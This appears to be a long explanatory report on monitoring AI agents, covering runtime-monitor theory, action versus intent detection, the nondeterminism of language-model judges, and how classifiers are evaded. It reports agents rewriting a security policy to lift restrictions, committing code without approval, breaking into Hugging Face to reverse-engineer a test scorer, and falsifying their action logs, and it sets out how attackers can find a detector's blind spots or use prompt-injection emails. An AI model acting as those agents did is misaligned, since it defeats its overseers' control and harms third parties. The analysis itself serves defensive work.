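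- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a partial run has broken the policy, nothing that follows can put it right.
- Any run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy like this a safety property, meaning that some "bad thing" never happens. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run, and σ[..i] its first *i* steps. Then Γ is a safety property if

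σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

In words, every unacceptable run has a step *i* after which no continuation τ could make it acceptable. The monitor has to stop the program before that step. If there is no such step, the monitor never observes enough to justify stopping the program.

Schneider's simplest example is a policy that no program may send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The first time the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, where it stops any attempt to send.

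The policy "No file leaves this network" also qualifies. An agent breaks it as soon as it sends a file to an outside address, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo that.

A monitor that sees only actions cannot enforce the policy "the agent acts in the user's interest". If an agent sells some of a user's shares, whether the sale was good for her depends on what happens to the price, what else the agent could have done, and why she needed the money. There may be no step at which a violation is visible in the record. A company can replace the policy with a rule that a monitor can enforce exactly, such as "no sale above $5,000 without the user's confirmation". But the rule will stop a larger sale that she would have welcomed and allow a foolish one for $4,000.

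Schneider discusses several other policies that need similar treatment:

| Policy | Enforceable as stated? | An enforceable substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Programs use only the files they have rights to | Yes | None needed |
| A customer who pays gets the service | No, because the service could still come later | After a payment, the seller may do nothing except provide the service |
| Nobody waits forever for a resource | No, because the wait could still end | Nobody waits more than a set number of steps |
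| No information leaks from a secret file | No, because it depends on how other possible runs would differ | No messages after reading the file |

Even some safety properties can't be enforced by a monitor. One example is a limit on waiting time measured in seconds rather than steps, because time keeps passing even after the monitor stops the program.

The last row of the table matters a lot for agents because a monitor can stop a customer file from leaving the network, but an agent may read the file and then mention one of its figures in an ordinary email. To rule out leaks, the monitor has to block every message the agent sends after reading the file, including harmless ones. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the looser policy, and that the strictest rule forbids every run. So a company can often guarantee that a policy holds if it accepts enough false alarms.

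Schneider's theorem supports action-based detection less than it might appear to, because an intent classifier that reads the session so far and blocks the next action is also a monitor of his kind and has the same limit. The theorem also assumes that the monitor tests each step correctly, which is easy when the test is whether an address is on a list and much harder when it is what an action is for. Later theorists showed that a monitor can enforce some further policies if it can suppress or insert actions instead of only stopping the program. That doesn't help with protecting the user's interest, because someone still has to define it.

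### Two incidents at unnamed companies

In his RSA Conference keynote on 24 March 2026, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told two stories that seem to favour watching actions. The listing, RSA Conference's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), advertised three "critical failures", but VentureBeat describes two incidents, both at Fortune 50 companies.

In the first case, a chief executive's agent lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. In the second, 100 agents shared a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One agent found a defect in some code, and another saved a fix to the code base without human approval. Both companies discovered what their agents had done by accident.

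These accounts need some caution because VentureBeat doesn't name the companies or cite any confirmation beyond Kurtz, whose company sells the kind of monitoring the stories support. The details also differ in SiliconANGLE (2026), where one company had given an agent the security policy to work with, and the Slack story is about a single agent that got around every security boundary. But the incidents are plausible, and useful as test cases even if some details are wrong.

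For the first incident, a suitable rule is "no agent may change a setting that controls what agents are allowed to do". This is a safety property, because an agent breaks it at the moment it makes the change. VentureBeat reports that CrowdStrike's sensor could have detected a change to a policy file, but that neither CrowdStrike nor the other vendors VentureBeat compared shipped a rule to detect it.

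Writing the rule also takes more work than it seems. The company has to list every setting the rule should cover, including cloud permissions and firewall rules that may not be on any machine with a sensor. It has to make exceptions for agents whose job is to maintain those settings. And the rule has to be stored where the agent can't edit it, or the agent could remove this restriction as well.

VentureBeat argues that an intent-based control would have missed the change because the call did not look malicious. That is a fair criticism of a detector that looks only for malice, but one that checks whether anyone authorized the action would have had a reason to block it, because a request to fix a problem doesn't authorize rewriting the policy. Nobody has shown whether such a detector would have caught this case.

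A rule for the second incident is "no code enters the shared repository until a person has approved that change". The monitor keeps a list of approved changes and checks each commit against it. This would stop Agent 12 even if nobody knew which agent had asked for the fix. Many code-hosting services already offer something similar.

Reconstructing the request would be difficult. VentureBeat says that CrowdStrike traces an agent's actions to the person it works for but does not link handoffs between agents. Zaitsev wants actions traced to the owner so that an agent never has more privileges than its owner. But if the record showed only the owner, an approval the agent gave under the owner's account might be mistaken for a person's.

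Both rules are easy to write after hearing the stories. If these companies had sensors on the right machines, the changes were probably in their records the whole time, but they lacked a rule that treated those changes as violations.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is much better documented, since both companies published accounts of it. Here too, people had accurate records for some time before they reached the right verdict.

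OpenAI's incident report describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. A monitoring tool had detected a port sweep, a scan for services that accept connections, inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents in the test were using a shared software store to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

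The tool detected the right activity, and the responders linked it to the right agents but misjudged how serious it was. Perhaps they expected a hacking test to produce this sort of traffic. If so, knowing the test's purpose made the alert seem less alarming, when the useful question was whether the test was supposed to reach those systems.

After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the software store offline, but it resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

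Hugging Face noticed the intrusion independently. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security records to separate real signals from daily noise, and a combination of these signals revealed the compromise. Kurtz said in September that the security systems had detected the activity but raised too few alarms to page the administrators, according to CRN. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

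When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had already used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model the system used or who was running it.

The origin of the break-in emerged on 20 July, a week after it ended. OpenAI had received an alert about unusual activity the day before but had seen no link to Hugging Face. While investigating, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside account. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. By matching their records, the two companies could connect the attack to OpenAI's agents without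 knowing the agents' motives.

### How investigators inferred the agents' motive

Establishing why the agents had done it took much more work. Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

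METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and cared less about stealing the answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their method. They hoped to find records of other runs on Hugging Face that would show how to satisfy the scorer.

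Both organisations had access to the agents' reasoning, and neither disputes that the agents broke in, but OpenAI describes the motive differently from METR, as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. METR's account is more detailed and fits the fact that agents already had the answers, so it is probably closer to the truth. Investigators could hardly have chosen between the two accounts from a log of connections and downloads, because an agent would have copied much the same material in either case.

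METR therefore had to rely on language, which Zaitsev regards as untrustworthy. But the agents' reasoning may have been the more reliable part of these transcripts. METR found little sign that agents were interested in manipulating their reasoning, but many tried to falsify the record of their actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, a command or its output was not what it appeared to be. All the cases METR saw were small tests, though it could not rule out having missed others.

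OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless OpenAI and METR are describing different runs or logs.

Schneider's theory accounts for this danger by assuming that the monitor's input matches what the program did and that the program can't alter the monitor. A transcript may not meet these assumptions if the agent can tamper with the software that produces it. A sensor the agent can't tamper with is much safer, and Zaitsev presumably has such a sensor in mind when he says that actions can be observed.

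A company could not investigate every action the way METR did. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits, and there was so much text that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable".

### When nobody knows what is normal

A baseline can catch behaviour that no rule anticipated, but it needs a stable pattern to compare with. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey published in November by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software. Nearly half of the security professionals surveyed said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective.

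The respondents were judging their own organisations, and the sponsor benefits if companies think they need better baselines. But they weren't sceptical of the method in general, since more than 81% said their organisations rely on behavioural anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree. About 76% keep baselines for user sign-ins, compared with roughly half for AI agents.

About 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, the accounts that programs use, than from people, so the difficulty with agents isn't simply that they are software. Many of these accounts do the same job on a schedule, whereas an agent chooses its own steps, which change with each request.

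Suppose a company raises an alert whenever an account contacts a system it hasn't used before, and a backup program and an AI agent each take 10,000 harmless actions a week. If the backup program contacts a new system once in 10,000 actions, it causes one false alert a week. If the agent does so once in 20 actions, it causes 500. The company can relax the rule for the agent, but then it will also miss more of the harmful actions that involve new systems.

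TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by Findlay Whitelaw of the security vendor Exabeam, explains why baselines for people don't transfer to agents. Work at three in the morning may be suspicious for an employee, but an agent can legitimately run all night and contact dozens of services within seconds as part of one task. Whitelaw recommends a separate baseline for each agent and warns that it may change at any point, since a new model version, for example, could suddenly change the agent's behaviour.

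Some agents don't run for long enough to establish a pattern of normal behaviour. A security chief in the Abnormal AI survey described activity on a virtual machine that lasted 30 seconds. A team may see the network traffic from such an agent without being able to tell which agent produced it. A company could pool the records of all agents that do the same kind of work, but the broader the pool, the more behaviour counts as normal.

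A baseline of normal behaviour can also include the behaviour that monitoring should detect. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in the software store in May. If OpenAI had built its baseline from June's traffic, the notes would have counted as normal.

### Ordinary steps and missing records

A series of actions can cause harm even if each one looks ordinary. Suppose an agent mistakenly refunds the same customer $40 every day for a month. A limit of $100 per refund would not block any of these payments, although they total $1,200. A monitor that keeps a running total for each customer would catch this, and Schneider's framework allows a monitor to remember earlier actions. The difficulty is that someone has to think of tracking the right total, and the monitor has to connect steps that may come from different sessions, agents or machines.

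Whitelaw suggests checking whether a sequence of actions stays consistent with the agent's objective. This could catch combinations nobody listed in advance, but it is intent-based detection, so it requires deciding what the objective permits, which is difficult.

An attacker can create the same problem deliberately by imitating normal behaviour closely enough to evade a system that looks for anomalies, as David Wagner and Paolo Soto warned in 2002.

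A monitor also misses anything that doesn't reach it. Schneider points out that the rule against sending after reading a file works only if the monitor covers every way of sending, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". VentureBeat reports that several vendors sell gateways that check an agent's tool calls, but if a company configures one badly, its agents may call the tools directly. The gateway's log will omit those calls and give false confidence by looking clean. Intent classifiers can have similar gaps. One deployed coding agent, for example, makes file edits that bypass its classifier.

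Even with OpenAI's help, METR did not have a complete record. Its data lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity, and the agents had also used other message boards. A sandbox reduces the number of routes a monitor has to cover, but people have to find the remaining routes before they can log them.

### Inferring intent from a pattern of actions

The two approaches overlap when a language model reads a record of behaviour and judges the purpose behind it. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested this with records from a trivia game. Twenty-five teams, each with three people and an AI assistant, played 25 rounds. The assistant helped for the first 10 rounds to gain the team's trust, then worked against the team for the other 15.

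The researchers gave language models extracts from these records and asked whether the assistant was adversarial. The models did not see the questions or the answer options, so they had to look for patterns in whom the players trusted and which choices they made. With equal numbers of helpful and adversarial extracts, guessing would be right half the time:

| Model | Accuracy with 10 rounds | Accuracy with 5 rounds |
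|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | not reported |

In the five-round test, GPT-4.1-mini had to answer without a reasoning step, and it labelled every extract harmless. After extra training on a few examples, it reached 82.6%.

When shown only one round, every model without extra training labelled every assistant helpful, so it raised no false alarms but missed every attack. This matters for agents because a detector that must approve each action as it comes may have little history early in a session. After training on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught 100% of adversarial rounds, up from 0%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 17.8%.

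At that rate, if the errors were independent, an assistant that behaved well for ten rounds would have about an 86% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. The researchers therefore counted flagged rounds and called an assistant malicious only when the count passed a threshold. Accuracy peaked at about 78% with the threshold at three. Waiting for more evidence reduced false alarms, but it also gives an adversarial assistant several rounds to do damage before the detector reacts.

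Musaffar and colleagues describe this as detecting intent from "action patterns alone", but the records also included the players' chat. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the models received the correct answers. One passage lists them as part of the input, and another says the researchers withheld them. Access to the answers would have made the task considerably easier by showing when the assistant was wrong.

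The results are also less precise than reported. The ten-round test had only 50 extracts, so chance could move an accuracy of 82% by about 11 points in either direction, but the paper reports a range of less than 2 points either way. All the extracts came from one game with one type of adversary, and the models are now old.

Still, the better models did well enough to show that behaviour can carry some information about purpose. Hugging Face similarly used a language model to sort its security records. In both cases the evidence was largely a record of actions, but a model had to interpret it to reach a verdict. Judging an agent by its actions instead of its explanations makes it harder for the agent to mislead a detector with words, but it could still choose actions that look cooperative. Musaffar and colleagues did not test an adversary that does this, and they recommend using such detectors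 only alongside other safeguards.

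## Does non-determinism make a language-model classifier unreliable?

A language model may give different verdicts on the same record of an agent's behaviour. Critics such as the programmer Simon Willison treat this as a reason to distrust AI-based protections. Varying verdicts do make a detector harder to test and its mistakes harder to investigate, but a detector whose verdicts vary can still be right nearly all the time.

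### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose an intent classifier answers in one word, with a score of 2 for "block" and 1 for "allow". At a temperature of 1, the software picks "block" 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it picks "block" 88% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it takes the token with the highest score, so the answer should be "block" every time.

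Temperature zero removes the random draw, but the scores can still shift slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds back down each time, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. If "block" and "allow" have almost the same score, a difference like this can change which one scores higher. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because the seed controls only the draws.

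Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, do many additions in parallel. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, argues that GPUs do not combine the results in whatever order they finish when a model answers a request. This argument contradicts a popular explanation for why the order of the additions would change between two runs, which Willison (2025) wrote that he had been led to believe. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

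The order of addition changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. An identical batch would produce identical answers, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't control.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct versions. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, while 8 gave New York City.

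Small differences like this matter more when a classifier writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because each word affects the ones after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, and that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change the output.

A provider may also replace the model behind a name that its customers keep using. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, compared two successive versions of Claude Sonnet as judges of other models' answers. Switching versions reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of models they ranked. A customer can avoid such changes by fixing the version, but only while the provider offers it. The platform Ayyagari used withdrew an older version of Gemini during the study.

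### How often verdicts change

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports the most relevant measurements. Five models used a written safety policy to judge whether records of what agents had done were safe or unsafe. Each model judged every record three times at temperature zero, with an identical prompt. The first column of figures below is the share of pairs of runs that disagreed.

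They then reworded the policy, and three people had to agree unanimously that each new wording meant the same as the old one. The other two columns show how much more often verdicts changed after rewording than between identical runs:

| Judge | Identical runs disagree | Extra changes, all equivalent rewordings | Extra changes, exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
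| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

Gemini's verdicts were very consistent when the same prompt was repeated, but they were the most sensitive to how the policy was phrased. GPT-5.6 Sol was less consistent on repeats, and its verdicts varied about as much between identical runs as they did after a rewording. A company that chose its judge by repeatability alone would have preferred Gemini, and its results would have depended more on who drafted the policy. Gemini's 7.6% rate of changed verdicts after rewording also excludes 153 comparisons in which its answer to the reworded policy was malformed. Counting those as changes would raise the rate to 26.6%.

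Even a small edit to the prompt changes the classifier's input. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version tags and audit dates to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed. The highest figure was for GPT-5.4-mini, so much of it may be that model's usual variation. Still, a monitor that inserts the current date into its instructions gives the model a different input each day.

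The rates in the first column may overstate the variation in ordinary traffic. For one of their two datasets, the researchers drew half the sample from records whose label depends on whether they are read strictly or leniently, although only about a tenth of that dataset is this ambiguous. But GPT-5.4-mini varied even more on the other dataset, which they hadn't selected for ambiguity, so the selection can't explain all of the variation.

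Language models used for other kinds of judging show a similar range. Ayyagari had four models compare pairs of answers, running every comparison ten times at temperature zero with a fixed model version. Two runs of the same comparison disagreed between 0.13% and 9.7% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures may be underestimates, because the platform could have returned some stored answers instead of computing new ones.

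*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether agents had admitted to leaving a job incomplete. The model judged each of 774 inputs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed on 705 inputs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had falsely claimed to have checked everything or had merely failed to mention the gap, a distinction that is subtle for people too.

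Higher temperatures make the variation much worse. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two general-purpose judges at a temperature of 1, and their preferences between two answers flipped about 14% of the time on average. On one reasoning question, the rate reached 56%.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five seeds at each temperature. Between 4.9% and 12% of requests got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial help or full help) at temperature 0, and between 12.6% and 23.6% did at temperature 1. Counting any change among five runs raised these figures, as did inconsistency in the model that labelled the responses. The figures also cover refusing requests, which is related to judging an agent's actions but isn't the same task.

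Batching on its own seems to explain only a small part of this. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) varied the batch conditions for three small models. Automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of safety results changed, but most of these apparent changes were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. A manual check of 63 candidates found 17 real changes, which implies a rate of about 0.16%.

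That is far below the 5% to 7% that Weng and colleagues found for three of their judges. Commercial services run much larger models on varied hardware. Ayyagari lists several ways this could add variation but doesn't test them. Outsiders can measure how much these services vary but can't easily find out why.

### Making a classifier repeatable

Non-determinism is a choice about how to run a model. Thinking Machines rewrote the basic operations so that the order of additions no longer depends on batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after some optimisation.

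Kadadekar tested a similar batch-invariant mode in vLLM, a widely used program for running open models. Of 55 cases where the result had apparently changed with the batch, 22 changed again under the standard settings and none did in the batch-invariant mode. A company that runs its own classifier can therefore switch off most of the variation, while one that uses a hosted model depends on the provider to do it. Even then, a new chip or software version can change the arithmetic, so the whole set-up has to stay fixed.

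A classifier can also skip the written verdict altogether. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside* describes one that works from a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while reading a text:

1. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the conversation.
2. The system takes a list of activations, *h*, from inside the model.
3. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, turns them into a score between 0 and 1. In its standard form, *s* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))), with the weights *w* and the constant *b* learned from labelled examples.
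4. If the score is above a threshold, such as 0.5, the system labels the conversation malicious.

The method involves no random draw and no written reasoning in which an early word could change the conclusion, so the same activations always give the same score. Training is also repeatable, because the method uses a logistic regression that *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Zenity's full paper on the method, notes is deterministic once the settings are fixed. Rounding may still shift the activations very slightly when the batch changes, so an input that scores 0.50001 could occasionally fall below a threshold of 0.5. Batch-invariant arithmetic would prevent this.

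An ordinary language-model judge can work in much the same way if the software compares its scores for "block" and "allow" with a threshold instead of sampling a word.

This tells us nothing yet about accuracy. Zenity Labs tested the activation-based classifier on whole datasets that it had kept out of the training, which is a demanding test because the classifier can't rely on quirks that the training and test examples share. For comparison, it asked the same Llama model to write a verdict in words:

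| Kind of input | Activations, low threshold | Activations, high threshold | Written verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests caught | 69.7% | 64.7% | 85.2% |
| Attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules caught | 71.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Injections in email, code and tables caught | 66.7% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| Injections in tool results caught | 99.2% | 91.5% | 21.5% |
| Attempts to extract secrets caught | 79.2% | 68.7% | 31.8% |
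| Harmless business requests flagged | 6.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |

Zenity Labs says the written verdict did worse in every category, but in its own figures the verdict did better on plainly harmful requests. The activations did much better on prompt injection, and that advantage would remain even if the written verdicts were perfectly repeatable.

Even at the high threshold, the classifier would flag 368 of 9,950 harmless actions if its false-alarm rate carried over to a company's agents, and it would flag the same 368 on a second run. Zenity Labs itself says the false-alarm rate is too high for the classifier to be used alone.

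A repeatable score may also rest on the wrong features. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that features from inside the model are open to "dataset shortcuts", patterns that mark the malicious examples in one dataset but mean nothing elsewhere. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later found that ending the prompt with an instruction to classify the input improved detection on unseen datasets by up to about four points on a 100-point AUROC scale. Meaningless labels worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", except at strict thresholds. So the form of the prompt affects the score even when the prompt doesn't specify what to look for.

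A classifier's performance can vary much more between kinds of traffic than between identical runs at temperature zero. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of one set of policy violations but 46% of the injections in AgentDojo. Its false-alarm rates were almost the same in both tests, at 9% and 10%, so leniency alone doesn't explain the extra misses.

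### Two detectors that each miss 5%

Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of harmful inputs. One is random and has a 5% chance of missing any given harmful input. The other is fixed and always misses the same 5% and catches the rest. If a company runs 1,000 harmful inputs through each detector once, both will miss about 50, so the company can't tell them apart by their miss rates.

They behave differently when someone tries again. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

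1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 20, this comes to 64%, so anyone who can submit a harmful input 20 times will probably get it past the random detector at least once. Repeating an input that the fixed detector catches never works.

The fixed detector has a worse weakness than the random one. An attacker who tries twenty different harmful inputs, chosen at random, also has a 64% chance of finding at least one that it misses. That input then works every time, whereas the random detector would still catch it on 95% of later attempts.

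Suppose a thief wants to get 100 stolen files past each detector. He needs about 2,000 attempts against the random detector and sets off about 1,900 alerts. He needs about 20 attempts to find an input that gets past the fixed detector, which sets off about 19 alerts, and he can then reuse that input for the other 99 files without setting off any more. A thief who wants one file needs about 20 attempts against either detector.

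Most real classifiers probably fall somewhere between these extremes, with some inputs that they always catch, some that they always miss and some that could go either way. The average miss rate doesn't reveal the mixture:

| How a 5% miss rate is spread | At least one miss in 20 tries of one input | An input that got through once gets through again |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every input missed 5% of the time | 64% | 5% |
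| One input in ten missed half the time, the rest never | 10% | 50% |
| One input in twenty always missed, the rest never | 5% | 100% |

Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, somewhat resembles the middle row. On one benchmark, two runs disagreed 4.9% of the time. About 12% of the comparisons produced at least one differing verdict in ten runs, and on those the runs disagreed about 40% of the time. If the instability had been spread evenly, about 22% of the comparisons would have produced a differing verdict. Ayyagari measured consistency rather than missed attacks, but the result suggests that the 64% figure is too pessimistic for retries of a single typical input and far too optimistic for a few borderline ones.

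The formula also assumes that a blocked attempt has no consequences. A persistent attacker gets through the random detector only 5% of the time if the system suspends the agent after the first block, and 14% of the time if it does so after the third. Suspension matters even without an attacker, because an agent may retry a blocked command.

Storing the first verdict and reusing it for identical inputs would also stop such retries. But if the detector missed an attack by chance, it would then miss every identical input until someone cleared the stored verdict.

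### Voting over several runs

A company could run a non-deterministic classifier five times and take the majority verdict. A harmful action then gets through only if at least three of the five runs miss it. If the runs are independent and each misses with probability *p*, the chance is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

Taking the majority vote of five runs cuts the miss rate from 20% to about 6% for an action that a single run usually catches, but raises it from 60% to about 68% for one that a single run usually misses. This happens because voting makes the classifier return its usual answer more often, even when that answer is wrong. If half the harmful actions were of the first kind and half of the second, voting would reduce the overall miss rate only from 40% to 37% while using five times the computation.

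Blocking an action if any of the five runs flags it would do much more for the hard cases, cutting the miss probability from 60% to about 8%. But any of the five runs could also flag a harmless action, so a false-alarm rate of 2% would rise to nearly 10% if those errors were independent too. At a company with 9,950 harmless actions a week, that would mean about 956 false alarms instead of 199.

Real runs are not fully independent, because all five use the same model, instructions and evidence. If the email that withdrew a permission is missing from the input, it's missing for every run, and if the model misinterprets a policy clause in one run, it will probably do so in the others. A platform may also return a stored answer, which adds a vote but no information. Random draws can be independent for a given input, but across all harmful inputs, a miss on the first run makes a miss on the second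 much more likely.

Taking the majority of repeated verdicts may change little. Across eight repeated verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8, a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, so voting would have changed only about 2.3% of verdicts. The researchers' overall rates moved by less than one percentage point. This agreement doesn't show that the majority was right.

Combining different models should remove more accidental errors. Weng and colleagues found that rewording changed each model's verdicts on mostly different records. For every pair of models, of the records where rewording changed at least one model's verdict, it changed both on less than 20%. But all the models would still miss a fact that nobody gave them. A panel also has to settle real disagreements, since some pairs of judges gave the same verdict on only 63% of records.

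### What variation costs in practice

Non-determinism makes a classifier harder to test. If a classifier misses a certain theft 5% of the time, a single test of that theft will pass 95% of the time. A tester would have to run it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Larsen found that for Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the usual one 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. It is therefore important to repeat tests and to run them at the temperature the product uses.

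Variation between runs can also make a change to the system look better or worse than it is. Jing and colleagues changed only the seed between runs, and the results still differed. If an engineer had also edited the instructions between two of those runs, she could easily have attributed the difference to her edit.

Averages over many cases are steadier than single verdicts. Ayyagari's main judge picked the same top one, three and five models in all ten runs, although individual verdicts kept changing. A company can therefore often trust a miss rate from a large test even if it can't predict the verdict on any one action. The rankings were less stable for the two Claude Sonnet judges, whose top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

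After an incident, an investigator will want to know why the classifier allowed the action. If she runs the same input again and gets "block", she can't tell whether the first verdict was due to chance, the provider has changed the model, or the log is missing something the classifier received. Good records solve part of this problem. Jing and colleagues store every input with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so an auditor can verify what the classifier received. A company could also store the verdict, the score and the model version. These records would prove what verdict the classifier gave, but checking whether a repair would have prevented the incident requires running the classifier again, and the original model may no longer exist.

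Non-determinism also raises a question of fairness. If two employees make the same request with the same permission and the classifier blocks only one, the company will struggle to justify the decision to either. If the classifier made the same wrong decision for both, they could at least both appeal it, and a single correction would fix it for both.

The objection is strongest when it comes to guarantees. A non-deterministic classifier can't be guaranteed to block even an input that it blocked yesterday, whereas a repeatable one can, as long as nobody changes the model, the software or the hardware. But that guarantee covers only the exact inputs someone has tested, so it doesn't extend to a new message from an attacker. The verdicts of Gemini and Haiku hardly varied between identical runs, yet they still changed when the same policy was worded differently.

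Repeatability is valuable when a company has to explain its decisions or reproduce them later, but a repeatable classifier can still be inaccurate. If false-alarm rates are similar, most companies should choose a variable classifier that misses 2% of harmful actions over a repeatable one that misses 15%. They should also keep records of its decisions and limit retries.

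## How do intent classifiers fail when someone is trying to deceive them?

An attacker can choose which inputs an intent classifier has to judge, so the classifier's average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it will stop attacks. Suppose attacks of kind *i* make up a share *w*ᵢ of a test set, and the classifier misses a share *m*ᵢ of them. The miss rate on the test is Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ, but an attacker who knows which kind the classifier misses most often can use only that kind and get through at a rate equal to the largest *m*ᵢ.

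A classifier might miss 1% of familiar attacks and 90% of a rarer kind. If the test attacks are 98% familiar and 2% rare, the reported miss rate is 2.8%, but an attacker who uses only the rarer kind succeeds 90% of the time. Engineers could lower the reported rate to 2.3% by halving the misses on familiar attacks, without changing that attacker's success rate.

A classifier's miss rate in its worst region is an upper limit on how often an attacker will evade it. The actual rate may be lower, because the attacker has to find that region, his failed attempts may raise alarms, and the input still has to do the harm he wants. For false alarms on everyday traffic, the average rate is still the right measure, since users don't usually choose harmless requests in order to trigger the classifier.

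### A false reason for a request

A classifier that judges purpose from context often has to rely on the requester's own explanation of why a request is legitimate. Suppose an employee asks a scheduling agent to move a colleague's meeting and says that the colleague has agreed. The message would read the same if the colleague hadn't agreed, so a classifier that sees only the message can't tell the two cases apart, however well it understands language.

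OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email falsely stated that ChatGPT was authorized to process employee data, and it worked 50% of the time in a test with one user request. OpenAI says that filters between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch well-developed attacks of this kind. But it doesn't give the filters' miss rate, and the 50% measures only how often this one email worked on the agent.

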